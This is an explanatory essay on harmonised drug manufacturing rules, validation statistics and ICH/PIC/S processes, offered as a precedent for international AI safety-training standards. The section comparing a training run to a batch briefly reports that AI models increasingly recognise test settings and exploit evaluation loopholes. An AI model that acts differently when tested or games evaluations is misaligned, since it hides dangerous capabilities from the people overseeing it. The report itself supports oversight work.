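# Harmonized Drug Manufacturing Rules as a Precedent for International Standards on AI Training Procedures

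## What good manufacturing practice is, and why it is compared with AI training

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of rules on premises, people, records, testing and control that a drug manufacturer must follow. National inspectorates enforce it by inspecting factories, and dozens of countries now apply largely the same rules. The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an arrangement among 57 of these inspectorates, defines GMP as the part of quality assurance that "ensures that products are consistently produced and controlled" to standards suited to their intended use. The word "consistently" matters most, because a company must be able to repeat an excellent batch, and making one is little evidence that it can.

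GMP rules require each company to write down its own method for making a drug, follow it, and keep records that let an outsider check that it did. No international text prescribes how to make any particular drug. This approach is relevant to anyone who wants governments to agree on how companies should train AI models to be safe, because AI companies' methods change quickly and are largely secret, and just looking at a finished model, like looking at a finished pill, reveals little about it.

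### One tablet, from delivery to release

*Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, governs how an American factory makes an ordinary tablet. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces these rules and has amended them piecemeal since.

The tablet begins as a powder made of an active ingredient, which treats the patient, and inactive ones, which give the tablet bulk and hold it together. When drums of these ingredients arrive, staff check the labels and seals, give each lot a code and quarantine it until the company's quality control unit releases it. The unit may be one person or a whole department, but it must have the authority to reject anything from a drum of powder to a finished batch, and it must approve the procedures everyone else follows. It decides whether to release a lot by comparing samples with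 a specification, which is a written list of tests and the limits their results must meet. The factory must run at least one identity test of its own on each ingredient. It may accept the supplier's report for purity and strength if it periodically checks that the supplier's results are reliable.

Workers then weigh out the ingredients. One person adds each ingredient to the batch and another verifies it. If a machine adds the ingredient, one person verifies it. Manufacturers often turn the powder into granules before pressing it, either by compacting it into a ribbon and breaking that up or by wetting, drying and milling it. The granules then influence the quality of the tablet more directly than the original particles do, according to the American Pharmaceutical Review's *Particle Size Specifications for Solid Oral Dosage Forms*. A press stamps the granules into tablets. While it runs,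 staff take samples to check how much the tablets vary in weight, how fast they disintegrate and dissolve, and whether the mixing was thorough.

All the tablets from this run form a batch. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions*, a batch is a quantity "intended to have uniform character and quality, within specified limits" and made under a single manufacturing order in the same cycle of manufacture. Each batch has a number from which it must be possible to recover the complete history of how the company made and distributed the batch.

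Most of that history is in two documents. The master record is the recipe, which one person signs and another independently checks. The batch record is a copy of the recipe filled in for one batch, with the dates, machines, ingredient lots, weights, test results and the names of the people who performed and checked each significant step. It also gives the yield, the amount of product actually made. The company calculates in advance how much the ingredients should make, and it investigates if the yield is too far above or below that figure, because any missing or extra powder has to be explained.

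Before the batch leaves the factory, a laboratory tests a sample. For a tablet of this kind, Pharmaceutical Technology (2009) lists the usual properties of interest as the amount of active ingredient, the consistency of that amount from tablet to tablet, how fast the tablet dissolves, and impurities. The industry calls these critical quality attributes, meaning measurable properties that must stay within limits for the product to be acceptable. The quality control unit then reviews the whole record. If it finds an unexplained discrepancy, the company must investigate it and check other batches that may share the fault. The factory also keeps a reserve sample of at least twice the amount needed to repeat nearly all the tests. It normally keeps both the sample and the records until a year after the expiry date.

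An inspector may arrive long after a factory has pressed the tablets, too late to watch the work. She can still ask for the written procedure and the batch record, copy both, and check whether they agree.

A company that breaches GMP can face legal action even when its tablets are fine. US law calls a drug "adulterated" if the way it was made breaches GMP. The FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* explains that this does not necessarily mean anything is wrong with the drug. Even without direct evidence of a defect, the agency can ask a court to seize the stock or to order the company to correct its practices.

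### Why testing the finished product is not enough

Testing finished tablets is not a reliable substitute for controlling how they are made, because a small sample can easily miss defects. The FDA gives the example of a manufacturer that may test 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. If one tablet in a thousand were defective, the batch would contain 2,000 bad tablets, but the chance of finding even one in a random sample of 100 would be under 10%.

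The limits of testing a sample are clearest for injectable drugs, which must be sterile. If 1% of the vials in a large batch are contaminated, the chance that 20 vials drawn at random are all clean is 0.99^20, or about 82%. A test of 20 vials would therefore detect the contamination only about 18% of the time and otherwise pass the batch. In general, for a contamination rate *p* and a sample of *n* vials, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

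| Share of vials contaminated | 20 vials tested | 100 vials tested | 300 vials tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 26% |

These figures overstate how well the test works, since they assume that a contaminated vial always shows growth in the laboratory. Larger samples don't help much. The testing company Nelson Labs calculates that if one vial in a thousand is contaminated, doubling the sample to 40 still gives only a 3.9% chance of detecting the contamination. The test also destroys the vials it examines, so a company that tested every vial would have none left to release, as BioPharm International's *Addressing Limitations of Sterility Testing* points out. The same article traces the complaint about small samples to a 1956 paper by D. Bryce.

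Pharmacopoeias, the official compendia of drug standards, acknowledge the limits of testing. According to the US chapter *71 Sterility Tests*, a satisfactory result indicates only that the laboratory found no microorganism in the sample it examined. Assurance that the batch is sterile comes mainly from validation, which is evidence that the sterilising process works reliably. Release tests are still compulsory, and they catch gross failures well, as the top row of the table suggests. For rare failures, regulators rely on the process.

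### How the rules spread

Regulators drew this conclusion in the 1960s. The World Health Organization (WHO, 2017) dates the US requirement to 1962, when a new law authorised the FDA to demand compliance with GMP. (The same law, passed after the thalidomide disaster, required proof that new drugs work. Thalidomide was sold in 46 countries and left an estimated 10,000 babies with deformities, but the fault lay in the drug itself, and better factories would not have helped.) Consultants drafted a GMP text for the WHO in 1967, and the organisation published its first guidance in 1969. In October 1970 the European Free Trade Association, which then had ten member countries, founded the Pharmaceutical Inspection Convention, a treaty for recognising one another's factory inspections, with GMP guidelines based on the WHO's. In April 1990, according to Cauchon, Moore and Potter (2021), regulators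 and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The last country to join the 1970 treaty was Australia, in January 1993. It had become clear in the early 1990s that an incompatibility with European law prevented the treaty from admitting new countries, so its members set up a looser scheme beside it on 2 November 1995, according to PIC/S, the name now used for the treaty and scheme together. PIC/S (2026) describes the scheme, unlike the treaty, as legally non-binding.

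ICH produces a GMP guide for active ingredients and technical guidelines on what companies must study and submit to show that a medicine is sound. PIC/S maintains the general GMP guide, trains inspectors, and assesses the inspectorates that apply to join.

### A training run in the same terms

A training run is one execution of a training procedure. It produces one set of weights, the numbers that determine how an AI model responds to its input. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a general-purpose model into stages that resemble those of factory production.

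Developers first gather data, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and harmful material. In pre-training, the general stage, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Whenever the model's output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. The resulting model has broad knowledge but no consistent way of using it. Developers then teach most of the safety behaviour in post-training, such as declining to help someone build a weapon. They may train the model on examples of good answers, or let it produce its own answers and reward those that people or an automatic checker judge to be better. They alternate between post-training and evaluation, which tests what the model does, until the results meet their own specification. They then build the model into a product, often with filters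 around it, release it, and keep monitoring and updating it.

A training run involves many random choices, such as the order in which the training data is presented, and a number called the seed fixes them. Two runs of the same procedure with different seeds produce models with different weights, much as two batches made from the same master record are never quite identical. Only experiments can show whether the two models also behave differently in ways that matter for safety.

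The parallel between a training run and a batch is loose in one respect. A batch is two million slightly different tablets, whereas a run produces one model, and every copy of it is exact. Evaluators therefore need to sample the situations in which the model will be used, which are unlimited, rather than the copies. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of a million. An evaluation of 10,000 typical conversations has about a 1% chance of finding it. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems each week. If each of them had one conversation, a failure rate of one in a million would produce about 700 failures a week.

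Testing a model does not use it up, so developers can run far more tests than a drug laboratory can, and can aim them at suspected weak points instead of sampling at random. But unlike a vial of medicine, a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. This problem is worse than a small sample because more testing of the same kind does not fix it. Regulators therefore have a reason to look at how a company trained the model as well as how the model performed.

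### The problem for a common text

If several countries agree that any company training a powerful model must teach it to refuse to help with biological weapons, someone has to draft the clause.

One draft might require 100,000 training examples of refusal, each written by a person. An inspector could count them, but the company could comply with 100,000 useless examples, and the method might be out of date before the countries ratified the agreement. Bengio and colleagues observe that capability improvements used to come largely from training bigger models on more data, but since the start of 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when in use. They also note a shift from human-labelled data towards machine-generated data.

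Another draft might require "adequate safety training". That wording would still apply however training methods changed, but inspectors in different countries could interpret it differently. Adding detail would again make the rule go out of date as methods change. The details an outsider would need to check the work (the data, the rewards and the order of the steps) are also the ones a company least wants a competitor or a foreign government to see.

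Drug rules contain both vague requirements and precise ones. The entire American requirement on lighting is "Adequate lighting shall be provided in all areas." The Code of Federal Regulations also requires a second person to examine each container of weighed ingredient and confirm that the weight matches the batch record. Any inspector can check this because the act leaves a record, and the rule applies to every drug because it doesn't specify which ingredient or how much. Those details stay in the company's files, which inspectors can see. This kind of text is a procedure specification, meaning a written statement of what must be done and recorded that is precise enough for an outsider to check. Vague words can still be useful, because what they require can change over time without an amendment. The FDA interprets "current" in the name of its rules as an obligation to keep up to date, so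 equipment that was the best available 10 or 20 years ago may be inadequate today.

To write such a specification for safety training, governments would need to meet two conditions that took drug regulators decades to meet. First, following the procedure has to make a good product likely. Drug companies support that claim with process validation, and sometimes with a design space, the range of inputs and settings they have shown to give acceptable quality. Second, inspectorates have to trust one another's findings, so PIC/S examines an applicant, often for years, before admitting it.

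The evidence on both points varies in strength. The drug texts are public and show what governments agreed on, but not whether factories comply. Studies of recalls, inspections and scandals provide evidence on whether compliance produces good medicines. For AI, the most direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers repeat a training run and measure how much the results differ. Drug regulators' attempt to write rules for AI in medicine factories is a narrower test, but it involves the people who know how to draft GMP. Comparisons by lawyers and policy researchers can identify where the two cases differ, but they do not measure how much the differences matter. Proposals for verifying training describe what an outsider might one day check without seeing the company's secrets.

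## What the international texts require and what they leave to the manufacturer

A company making a batch of tablets must follow both the GMP guide and its own recipe. The guide is public and nearly identical in every country that belongs to PIC/S. The recipe belongs to the company, and regulators are the only outsiders who read it. This division makes international agreement much easier, because governments can settle the guide's wording without discussing how anyone makes a particular drug.

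### The public guide and the private recipe

The introduction to PIC/S's *Guide to Good Manufacturing Practice for Medicinal Products* (2023) offers the guide to manufacturers as a basis for "specific rules adapted to their individual needs". The documentation chapter of PIC/S's *Guide to Good Manufacturing Practice for Medicinal Products Part I* (2023) requires an approved written recipe for each product and batch size, much like the American master record. The recipe's processing instructions must name the main equipment, the order in which workers add the materials, and the critical process parameters, meaning the settings whose variation affects a critical quality attribute. The guide gives "time, temp etc" as examples of such settings but leaves the actual values to the manufacturer.

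A company can't fill them in however it likes, because it must also comply with its marketing authorisation dossier, the largely confidential file in which it describes its product and process to a regulator before it may sell the drug. The PIC/S definition of GMP links the two with the words "as required by the Marketing Authorisation". A factory that departs from its approved recipe therefore breaks a public rule, even though the public can't read the recipe.

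Suppose the recipe includes a heating step. The company's chemists find that 70 °C works and put that temperature and their evidence in the dossier. A regulator's assessors question the evidence before approving the dossier. The factory copies the temperature into its processing instructions, an operator records the temperature the vessel reached, and an inspector later checks that the dossier, instructions and record agree. The international texts require the company to set a temperature, give reasons for it, record what happened and explain any departure, but they don't specify what the temperature should be.

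ICH has also standardised the dossier's table of contents, which it calls the Common Technical Document. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs for the European Union, publishes the details in *ICH guideline Q8 (R2) on pharmaceutical development* (2017). Section P.2 covers how the company developed the product, P.3.3 the manufacturing process, and P.5.6 the reasons for the limits in the product specification. Assessors in Tokyo and Amsterdam can therefore find the same kind of information in the same place.

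The PIC/S guide has no legal force unless a country gives it some. PIC/S (2021) invited its member authorities outside the European Economic Area to copy the April 2021 revisions into their own national guides. The scheme repeated the invitation for the current version, in force since 24 September 2026, which changes only an annex on reference samples. The EU has had its own guide since 1989, and whenever one body amends its text, the other follows. The remaining differences are small. For example, the person who certifies a batch for sale is an "authorised person" under PIC/S and a "Qualified Person" in the EU.

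### "Validated", "justified" and "appropriate"

Much of the guide depends on a handful of elastic words. They are easier to assess in actual clauses than in general.

Clause 5.24 applies when a company adopts a new formula or method. The company must show that the process, with the specified materials and equipment, will "yield a product consistently of the required quality". Clause 5.25 extends this to significant changes, including new equipment or materials, and requires the company to have them validated. The word "validated" settles several matters. Evidence has to exist, it has to concern this process on this equipment, and the company has to record the results and conclusions. A textbook showing that such processes generally work would not do. The clause does not settle how many batches to make, which statistical test to apply, or how much variation still counts as consistent. (Three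 batches became a common answer, which PIC/S now treats as a transitional provision, according to GMP Publishing's *Revised Recommendations on Qualification and Validation*.)

Under clause 5.17, companies should normally avoid making other goods in a drug factory, but they may do so "where justified" if they also take the guide's measures against cross-contamination. A company could, for example, try to justify filling shampoo bottles in a room meant for medicines. In practice, the burden of proof is on the company. An inspector can fault it for having no written reasons, without showing that the shampoo is dangerous. The same clause prohibits making pesticides in areas used for medicines, whatever the justification, unless the pesticides go into medicines. The drafters evidently reserved flat prohibitions for cases in which they thought no justification would be good enough.

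"Appropriate" is the vaguest of these words. Clause 3.12 requires production areas to have effective ventilation, with air controls appropriate to the products, the operations and the environment outside. A plant handling a powdered antibiotic in a dusty city will need more elaborate controls than one bottling cough syrup by the sea, and the company's engineers decide which ones. But they must consider the three factors listed in the clause, which do not include cost.

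The documentation chapter sets numbers only for things that don't depend on the drug. Like the American rules, the guide requires a company to keep batch records for at least a year after the batch expires, but it also requires the company to keep them for at least five years after the batch is certified. This rule works for both aspirin and vaccines, and advances in chemistry won't make it obsolete.

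The introduction also lets a company use methods that the guide doesn't describe, if the company has validated them and shown that they assure quality at least as well. A company with a new technology can therefore adopt it without waiting for dozens of countries to amend the guide.

This language is hardly more precise than the "adequate safety training" of the imagined AI treaty. It works better than it looks because the company must keep its reasons on file, and the inspector who reads them may have inspected fifty other factories and know what a reasonable answer looks like. The text alone cannot ensure that two inspectors interpret it the same way.

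### What each ICH guideline does

ICH labels its quality guidelines with the letter Q and a number. Five of them cover most of what a manufacturer has to know about its process.

Q7 is the GMP guide for active ingredients. PIC/S wrote the first draft and passed it to ICH, then adopted the finished text in 2001 and later made it Part II of its own guide. The two organisations' work therefore overlaps more than their separate memberships suggest.

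Q8 covers development, the stage when a company works out how to make the drug and what could go wrong. It is the source of quality by design, described below.

Q9, the guideline on risk management, describes methods for estimating how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, and sometimes how easily someone would detect it. Companies use the results to decide where to concentrate their controls. PIC/S, for instance, expects a company to use such an assessment to decide whether a drug needs its own building. ICH's implementation group distinguished critical quality attributes from critical process settings in a document published in the United States as FDA's *Q8, Q9, & Q10 Questions and Answers Appendix* (2012). Whether an attribute is critical depends mainly on how badly a failure would hurt the patient, so it stays critical however well the company controls it. Better control can change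 whether a process setting is critical, because that also depends on how likely and how detectable a problem is.

Q10 describes the quality system, meaning the management arrangements a company uses to monitor its processes, investigate failures and approve changes. EMA's *ICH Q8, Q9 and Q10 Questions and answers (R5)* (2025) says that a company does not have to describe this system in its application but should be able to show at the factory how it works.

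Q12 deals with changes after approval. Factories change constantly as machines wear out and suppliers close. Requiring a regulator's permission for every change would lead companies to put off improvements, but without any such requirement the approved dossier would soon be out of date. ICH (2020) intends the guideline to let companies that understand their processes well manage many changes themselves, with less oversight beforehand. It does this mainly through "established conditions", the elements of the dossier that a company cannot change without telling the regulator. The company proposes which elements have this status and how it will report changes to each, and the regulator agrees or objects. The company can change everything else in the dossier under its own quality system.

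An annex in EMA's *ICH guideline Q12 on technical and regulatory considerations* describes three ways to handle the blending of powders for a tablet. In the first, the company fixes its settings. In the second, it has a design space for speed and time, and in the third, it commits to a measured result for the blend. The entries below give each setting and what the company must do to change it.

| | Fixed settings | Design space | Measured result |
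|---|---|---|---|
| Method of mixing | Diffusion; prior approval | Diffusion; prior approval | Diffusion; prior approval |
| Type of blender | V-shaped; moderate-level notification | V-shaped; low-level notification | No report |
| Speed | 20 rpm; moderate-level notification | 10–20 rpm; moderate-level notification to change the range | 15 rpm; no report |
| Time | 20 minutes; moderate-level notification | 15–25 minutes; moderate-level notification to change the range | 20 minutes; no report |

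The more a company knows or measures, the less of its recipe the regulator holds fixed. But every version requires prior approval for a switch to a different principle of mixing, however well the company measures the outcome.

### How a guideline becomes a national rule

After the ICH Assembly approves a topic, a guideline goes through five steps. At Step 1, a working group of experts from regulators and industry drafts a technical document. At Step 2, the members confirm that they agree on it, and the regulators endorse it as a draft guideline. At Step 3, the regulators publish the draft in their regions and collect comments. They adopt a final text at Step 4, and at Step 5 they bring it into force in their own regions by whatever legal means they have.

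The newest example is Q1, the guideline on stability testing, in which companies store samples of a drug and test them over time to learn how long it keeps. *ICH releases overhauled stability guideline for consultation* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that ICH issued the Step 2 draft on 17 April 2025 as a single text to replace five older guidelines, and that it added topics such as advanced therapies. The ICH Assembly adopted the guideline at its meeting in Prague on 17 and 18 November 2026, and ICH announced the adoption the next day. *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* (2026), from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports that the final version appeared on 26 November with several changes from the draft. Nineteen months passed between the draft and the final text. Regulators can now implement the guideline, and companies need not follow it until their country's regulator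 does so.

The whole process can take much longer. For a guideline on studies that use data from ordinary medical care, the Assembly approved the topic in June 2021, the draft followed in May 2024 and the final text in September 2025 (RAPS, 2025). That is more than four years, not counting implementation.

Implementation can be quick where a regulator has a routine for it. *Annex 2* of ICH's guideline on clinical trials passed Step 4 on 3 June 2026, and the EU's medicines committee adopted it 22 days later, with effect from 15 January 2027 (*EMA publishes Consolidated ICH E6(R3) Guideline*, 2026). Other countries adopt guidelines in bulk. In May 2026 Egypt's factory inspectors issued a notice to companies titled *Adoption of The International Council for Harmonizations (ICH); Quality Guidelines* (2026).

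An ICH text does not override national law. The draft of Q12 said that established conditions were "not fully compatible" with the legal framework in some regions. The final version drops that statement and instead encourages regulators to publish information for companies, according to Pharmaceutical Engineering's *Summary of key content changes from ICH Q12* (2020). Citeline's *Differences Put Aside As ICH Finalizes Guide On Post Approval Changes* lists the EU among the regions where the conflict arose. Removing the statement did not change EU law, so countries can agree on a technical text and still apply it differently for years.

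### Industry's part in writing the rules

Critics object that ICH lets companies help write the rules they will have to obey. Industry associations were among its founders, and their experts still sit in the working groups alongside regulators' experts. Patients have much less say than either group. Critics worry that the rules will be too lenient. They also worry that the rules will suit large firms, which can spare experts for years of meetings and already do most of what the drafts require, and will disadvantage small manufacturers and poorer countries.

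Defenders reply that regulators would write worse rules alone, because companies hold much of the knowledge of how processes fail. They add that only regulators adopt the final text, after a consultation open to anyone, and that each government still decides whether to apply it. ICH has also broadened its membership. *ICH announces organisational changes* reports that it invited regulators from around the world to join those of Europe, Japan, the United States, Canada and Switzerland. The same reform made room for more sectors of industry, so it did more to address the exclusion of governments than concerns about companies' influence.

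The reply is convincing about who makes the decision but less so about who frames it, because a regulator voting at Step 4 chooses whether to accept a text that industry experts have helped shape from the beginning. Q12, for example, reduces the need for prior approvals, which saves companies time and money and frees assessors to look at riskier changes, so both industry and regulators had a reason to want it. This makes it hard to tell from the text whether industry captured the process or simply contributed to it. The better test is whether drugs made under the resulting rules are good, which requires evidence from outside the documents.

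PIC/S is a partial counterexample, since its members are inspectorates, not companies. But Part II of its guide is an ICH text, so industry has still had some influence on it.

### Quality by design, step by step

Q8 states that "quality cannot be tested into products", a conclusion regulators had drawn decades earlier because tests on small samples are weak evidence of quality. Under quality by design, ICH's most ambitious attempt to act on this conclusion, the company learns which inputs affect quality, and by how much, and then controls those inputs.

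Work begins with a target profile, a summary of what the finished product should be like. A company might aim for a 50 mg tablet that patients swallow once a day, dissolves within half an hour and keeps for two years. The company derives the tablet's critical quality attributes from this profile. One might be the level of an impurity that forms when the active ingredient gets hot, with 0.50% as the highest acceptable level.

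The company then looks for whatever might affect that level. Q8 illustrates the search with a fishbone diagram for a tablet, which shows a few dozen possible causes, from the speed of the press to the training of the operator. A team ranks them by how likely they are to create a problem, how serious the problem would be and how easily anyone would notice it, then tests the top-ranked ones by experiment. Those that prove to matter are the critical process parameters, in this case the temperature and duration of a heating step.

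The experiments need to vary several settings together. A chemist who changes one at a time will miss interactions, where the effect of one setting depends on the level of another. In Q8's example of drying granules, starting moisture and temperature interact in producing a breakdown product, while particle size interacts with neither. Companies therefore use formal experimental designs, which spread a limited number of trials over the possible combinations so that statisticians can separate the effects.

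The result may be a design space, which Q8 defines as the "multidimensional combination and interaction" of material properties and process settings that the company has shown "to provide assurance of quality". The guideline gives an example with two unnamed granulation settings and a target of more than 80% of the drug dissolving. If the first setting is 46, the second may be from 0 to 1.5. If the second is 0.8, the first may be from 43 to 54. The full region has a curved edge, so a company may prefer to register a rectangle inside it, with the first setting limited to 44 to 53 and the second to 0 to 1.1. The rectangle excludes some acceptable combinations, but its limits are easier for an operator to follow because neither setting's range depends on the other.

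The last element is the control strategy, the planned set of checks that keeps the process running as intended. It can include tests on incoming materials, alarms on the vessel, measurements during production and tests on the finished tablets. The company proposes it in the dossier, the regulators agree to it and inspectors later review how the factory applies it. Every product needs a control strategy, with or without a design space. The FDA appendix advises relying more on process controls for properties that are hard to measure by testing, such as sterility.

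Some companies go further and release batches based on measurements taken during production, without testing the finished product for the same attributes. If those measurements fail, ICH does not allow the company to release the batch by testing the finished product instead. The company must investigate and decide whether to release the batch based on what it finds.

### What a company gains from a design space

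This work gives the company more freedom to adjust its process, because under Q8 "Working within the design space is not considered as a change." If the regulator has approved a design space that runs from 65 to 75 °C, the company can move from 70 to 68 °C without filing anything. If it moves outside that range, it would normally have to start the regulatory procedure for a change after approval. The company proposes the boundary and must support it with evidence, and the regulator has to assess and approve it.

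None of this is compulsory. Under the traditional approach, which ICH calls "minimal", a company typically studies one variable at a time, fixes its process and relies heavily on testing the finished product. EMA's questions and answers confirm that regulators fully accept applications based on this approach, although they encourage the enhanced one. Even a company that adopts quality by design doesn't have to claim a design space, and regulators don't expect one for drugs already on the market.

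ICH describes the uptake of design spaces only loosely. An appendix to Q8 places current practice typically somewhere between the minimal and enhanced approaches, but it does not count how many applications claim a design space. The prominence of design spaces in guidelines is not evidence that most drugs have one. A company pays for the experiments at the start and benefits only if it later wants to change its settings, so a firm with a stable process and an old, cheap drug may reasonably decide not to establish one.

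### A design space in numbers

The imaginary heating step shows both how a design space works and what the definition omits. All the figures are invented. Suppose that experiments give this formula for the average impurity, where *T* is the temperature in degrees Celsius and *t* is the time in hours:

Impurity (%) = 0.20 + 0.01(*T* − 60) + 0.02(*t* − 2)

At 60 °C for two hours, the impurity averages 0.20%. Each extra degree adds 0.01 percentage points and each extra hour adds 0.02. The limit is 0.50%.

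A company that studied one setting at a time would misjudge which combinations are safe. It would find that it could raise the temperature to 90 °C at 2 hours, or extend the time to 17 hours at 60 °C, before reaching the limit. Both findings are correct, but a batch heated at 90 °C for 17 hours would average 0.80% impurity. The combined ranges are unsafe even without an interaction in the formula, because the two effects add up. Q8 therefore does not accept a set of separately proven ranges as a design space.

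The company might instead draw a line through all the combinations that give exactly 0.50% and claim everything on or below it. One point on that line is 80 °C for 7 hours, since 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.50. But the formula predicts an average, and real batches scatter around it. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, half of the batches made at 80 °C for 7 hours will be above the limit.

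At 70 °C for 4 hours, the average is 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.34. The limit is 0.16 higher, or 3.2 standard deviations. About 0.07% of a bell curve's area lies above that point, so fewer than one batch in 1,000 will fail.

| Temperature and time | Average impurity | Standard deviations below the limit | Batches that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C, 7 hours | 0.50% | 0 | 50% |
| 75 °C, 6 hours | 0.43% | 1.4 | 8% |
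| 70 °C, 6 hours | 0.38% | 2.4 | 0.8% |
| 70 °C, 4 hours | 0.34% | 3.2 | 0.07% |

All four rows are inside the region the company drew, and under Q8 the company could move between them without reporting a change. A design space therefore needs a stated probability as well as a boundary. The boundary depends heavily on that probability. At 70 °C, heating can last up to 12 hours if only the average must not exceed the limit, about 6.2 hours if at least 99% of batches must pass, and about 4.3 hours if 99.9% must pass.

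Even these figures depend on the formula being exactly right, and the formula comes from a limited number of experiments. If the true average at 70 °C for 4 hours were 0.39% instead of 0.34%, about 1.4% of batches would fail, twenty times as many as predicted. A careful company therefore states both the share of batches that will pass at every setting in the region and how confident it is in that share.

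The FDA appendix explains that a suitable set of experiments gives a level of confidence that applies to the whole design space, including its edges. It also warns that ordinary variation is more likely to push a process out of the space when it runs near an edge. But it does not specify a level of confidence, and Q8's definition of a design space does not mention probability. Companies usually develop design spaces on small equipment, and the EMA answers do not require them to run full-size validation batches at the outer limits. A company may therefore never have made a commercial batch in some parts of an approved design space, and its control strategy has to cover the remaining risk.

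In this example the patient would probably be safe anyway. An impurity that forms in a well-mixed vessel spreads evenly through the batch, so a laboratory would catch most of the failed batches and the company would bear the cost of discarding them. The missing probability matters much more for defects that a test of the finished product is likely to miss, because patients then depend mostly on the claim about the process for protection.

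### Agreement on paper

None of these texts shows whether factories comply. For example, PIC/S requires workers to complete their records at the time of each action, and all its members have accepted that wording. But an operator on a night shift may leave the temperature column blank and fill it in from memory at six in the morning, and the finished page could look the same as one completed on time.

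## Process validation, and its use on products and software that vary

An accurate batch record shows only how one batch turned out, so regulators also want process validation, which means collecting evidence that a process consistently yields a product meeting its specification. The FDA's current approach dates from January 2011, when *Process Validation: General Principles and Practices* replaced a 1987 guideline. Companies had often treated validation as a hurdle at the end of development, making three good batches and then writing and filing a report. The 2011 guidance spreads validation over the whole life of the product, in three stages.

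### From design to continued verification

In the first stage, process design, the company learns how its process behaves, mostly on small equipment. It runs the experiments that might support a design space, such as those on the imaginary heating step, and chooses its controls. Early experiments need not follow GMP, but they must be scientifically sound and the company must keep records of them.

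The second stage, process qualification, starts with checks on the building and machines. Engineers might show that every part of a full vessel reaches 70 °C. The company then makes commercial-size batches with the operators, equipment and written procedures it will use for routine production. It sets out in a protocol beforehand how many samples to take and which results count as success. Staff take more samples from these batches than they will from routine ones. The company normally cannot sell the drug until this stage succeeds. The FDA does not set the number of batches, but the company must justify the number it chooses.

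Continued process verification, the third stage, lasts as long as the drug is on the market. The company collects results from every batch and looks for drift, which might come from a worn seal or a supplier that has started grinding its powder differently. The FDA recommends continuing the heavier sampling until the company has enough data to estimate how much the process varies. It also warns that qualifying a process without understanding that variation may not adequately assure quality.

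### How much room a process has

Companies often summarise variation with the capability index, or Cpk:

Cpk = (distance from the process average to the nearest limit) ÷ (3 × standard deviation)

At 70 °C for 4 hours, the imaginary heating step gave an average impurity of 0.34%, with a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points and a limit of 0.50%. Its Cpk, which is the distance from the average to the nearest limit divided by three standard deviations, is therefore 0.16 ÷ 0.15, or about 1.07. Many manufacturers aim for at least 1.33, which puts the limit at least four standard deviations from the average.

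An off-centre average lowers the index, as does scatter. Suppose tablets must contain between 95% and 105% of the labelled dose, and batches average 101% with a standard deviation of 1.25. The upper limit is nearer, so the Cpk is 4 ÷ 3.75, again 1.07, and about 7 batches in 10,000 will fail. If the company moves the average to 100% without reducing the scatter, the Cpk rises to 1.33 and the failure rate falls to about 6 in 100,000.

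These failure rates assume that results follow a bell curve and that the company knows the true average and standard deviation, but in practice it estimates both. A Cpk of 1.33 calculated from 30 batches has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.97 to 1.69, so the process might meet its specification comfortably or only marginally.

### What three clean batches prove

Three successful batches are, by themselves, very weak evidence that a process is reliable. A process that spoils one batch in five will still produce three good ones in a row 51% of the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The upper limit on the failure rate after *n* straight successes is the rate *p* at which such a run would have only a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

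| Batches made, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A company making one batch a week would need more than a year to make 59, and some drugs for rare diseases will never reach that number. Regulators still approve drugs after a handful of qualification batches.

A measurement gives more information than a pass result. Suppose the three batches contain 0.29%, 0.34% and 0.39% impurity. All pass, and the results also suggest an average of 0.34% and a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points. But three results give a very imprecise estimate of the standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval from about half the estimate to more than six times it. If the true standard deviation were six times the estimate, nearly a third of batches would fail.

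The company's chemists can rule out a spread that wide. It would put many batches on the bell curve below zero impurity, which is impossible, and dozens of small-scale runs in the first stage would already have shown such variation. The qualification batches then only have to confirm that the process behaves at full size as the earlier work predicted. Three batches can do that tolerably well if the earlier work was good, but if it was poor, the company has little evidence beyond the table above.

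Continued monitoring is meant to catch what the company got wrong earlier. Staff plot each batch's result on a control chart, with alarm lines usually set three standard deviations above and below the average. Large shifts show up quickly, but small ones take longer. If the average impurity rose by one standard deviation, to 0.39%, each new batch would have only about a 2% chance of crossing the upper alarm line, even though the failure rate would have risen twentyfold. Companies therefore also look for patterns, such as eight batches in a row above the old average. The chance that a given set of eight batches does this is 1 in 256 if the average hasn't changed, but about 1 in 4 after a shift of this size.

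Past results are evidence about future batches only while the process stays the same. If a company changes a supplier or machine after 200 batches, it has to argue that the results from those batches still apply to the 201st.

### The PIC/S revision of 2026

International guidance has changed in the same direction. PIC/S's *Recommendations on Qualification and Validation* (2026), which took effect on 1 October 2026 and replaced a 2007 version, gives inspectors and companies a common explanation of Annex 15, the part of the GMP guide on validation. According to *Revision of PIC/S PI 006*, the new version replaces the traditional expectation of three batches with a number that the company justifies on scientific and risk grounds. It also rules out retrospective validation, in which a company declared an old process valid based on past batches. *Detailed Analysis of the PIC/S Document 'Recommendations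 on Qualification and Validation'* notes that the chapter on process validation is no longer limited to non-sterile products.

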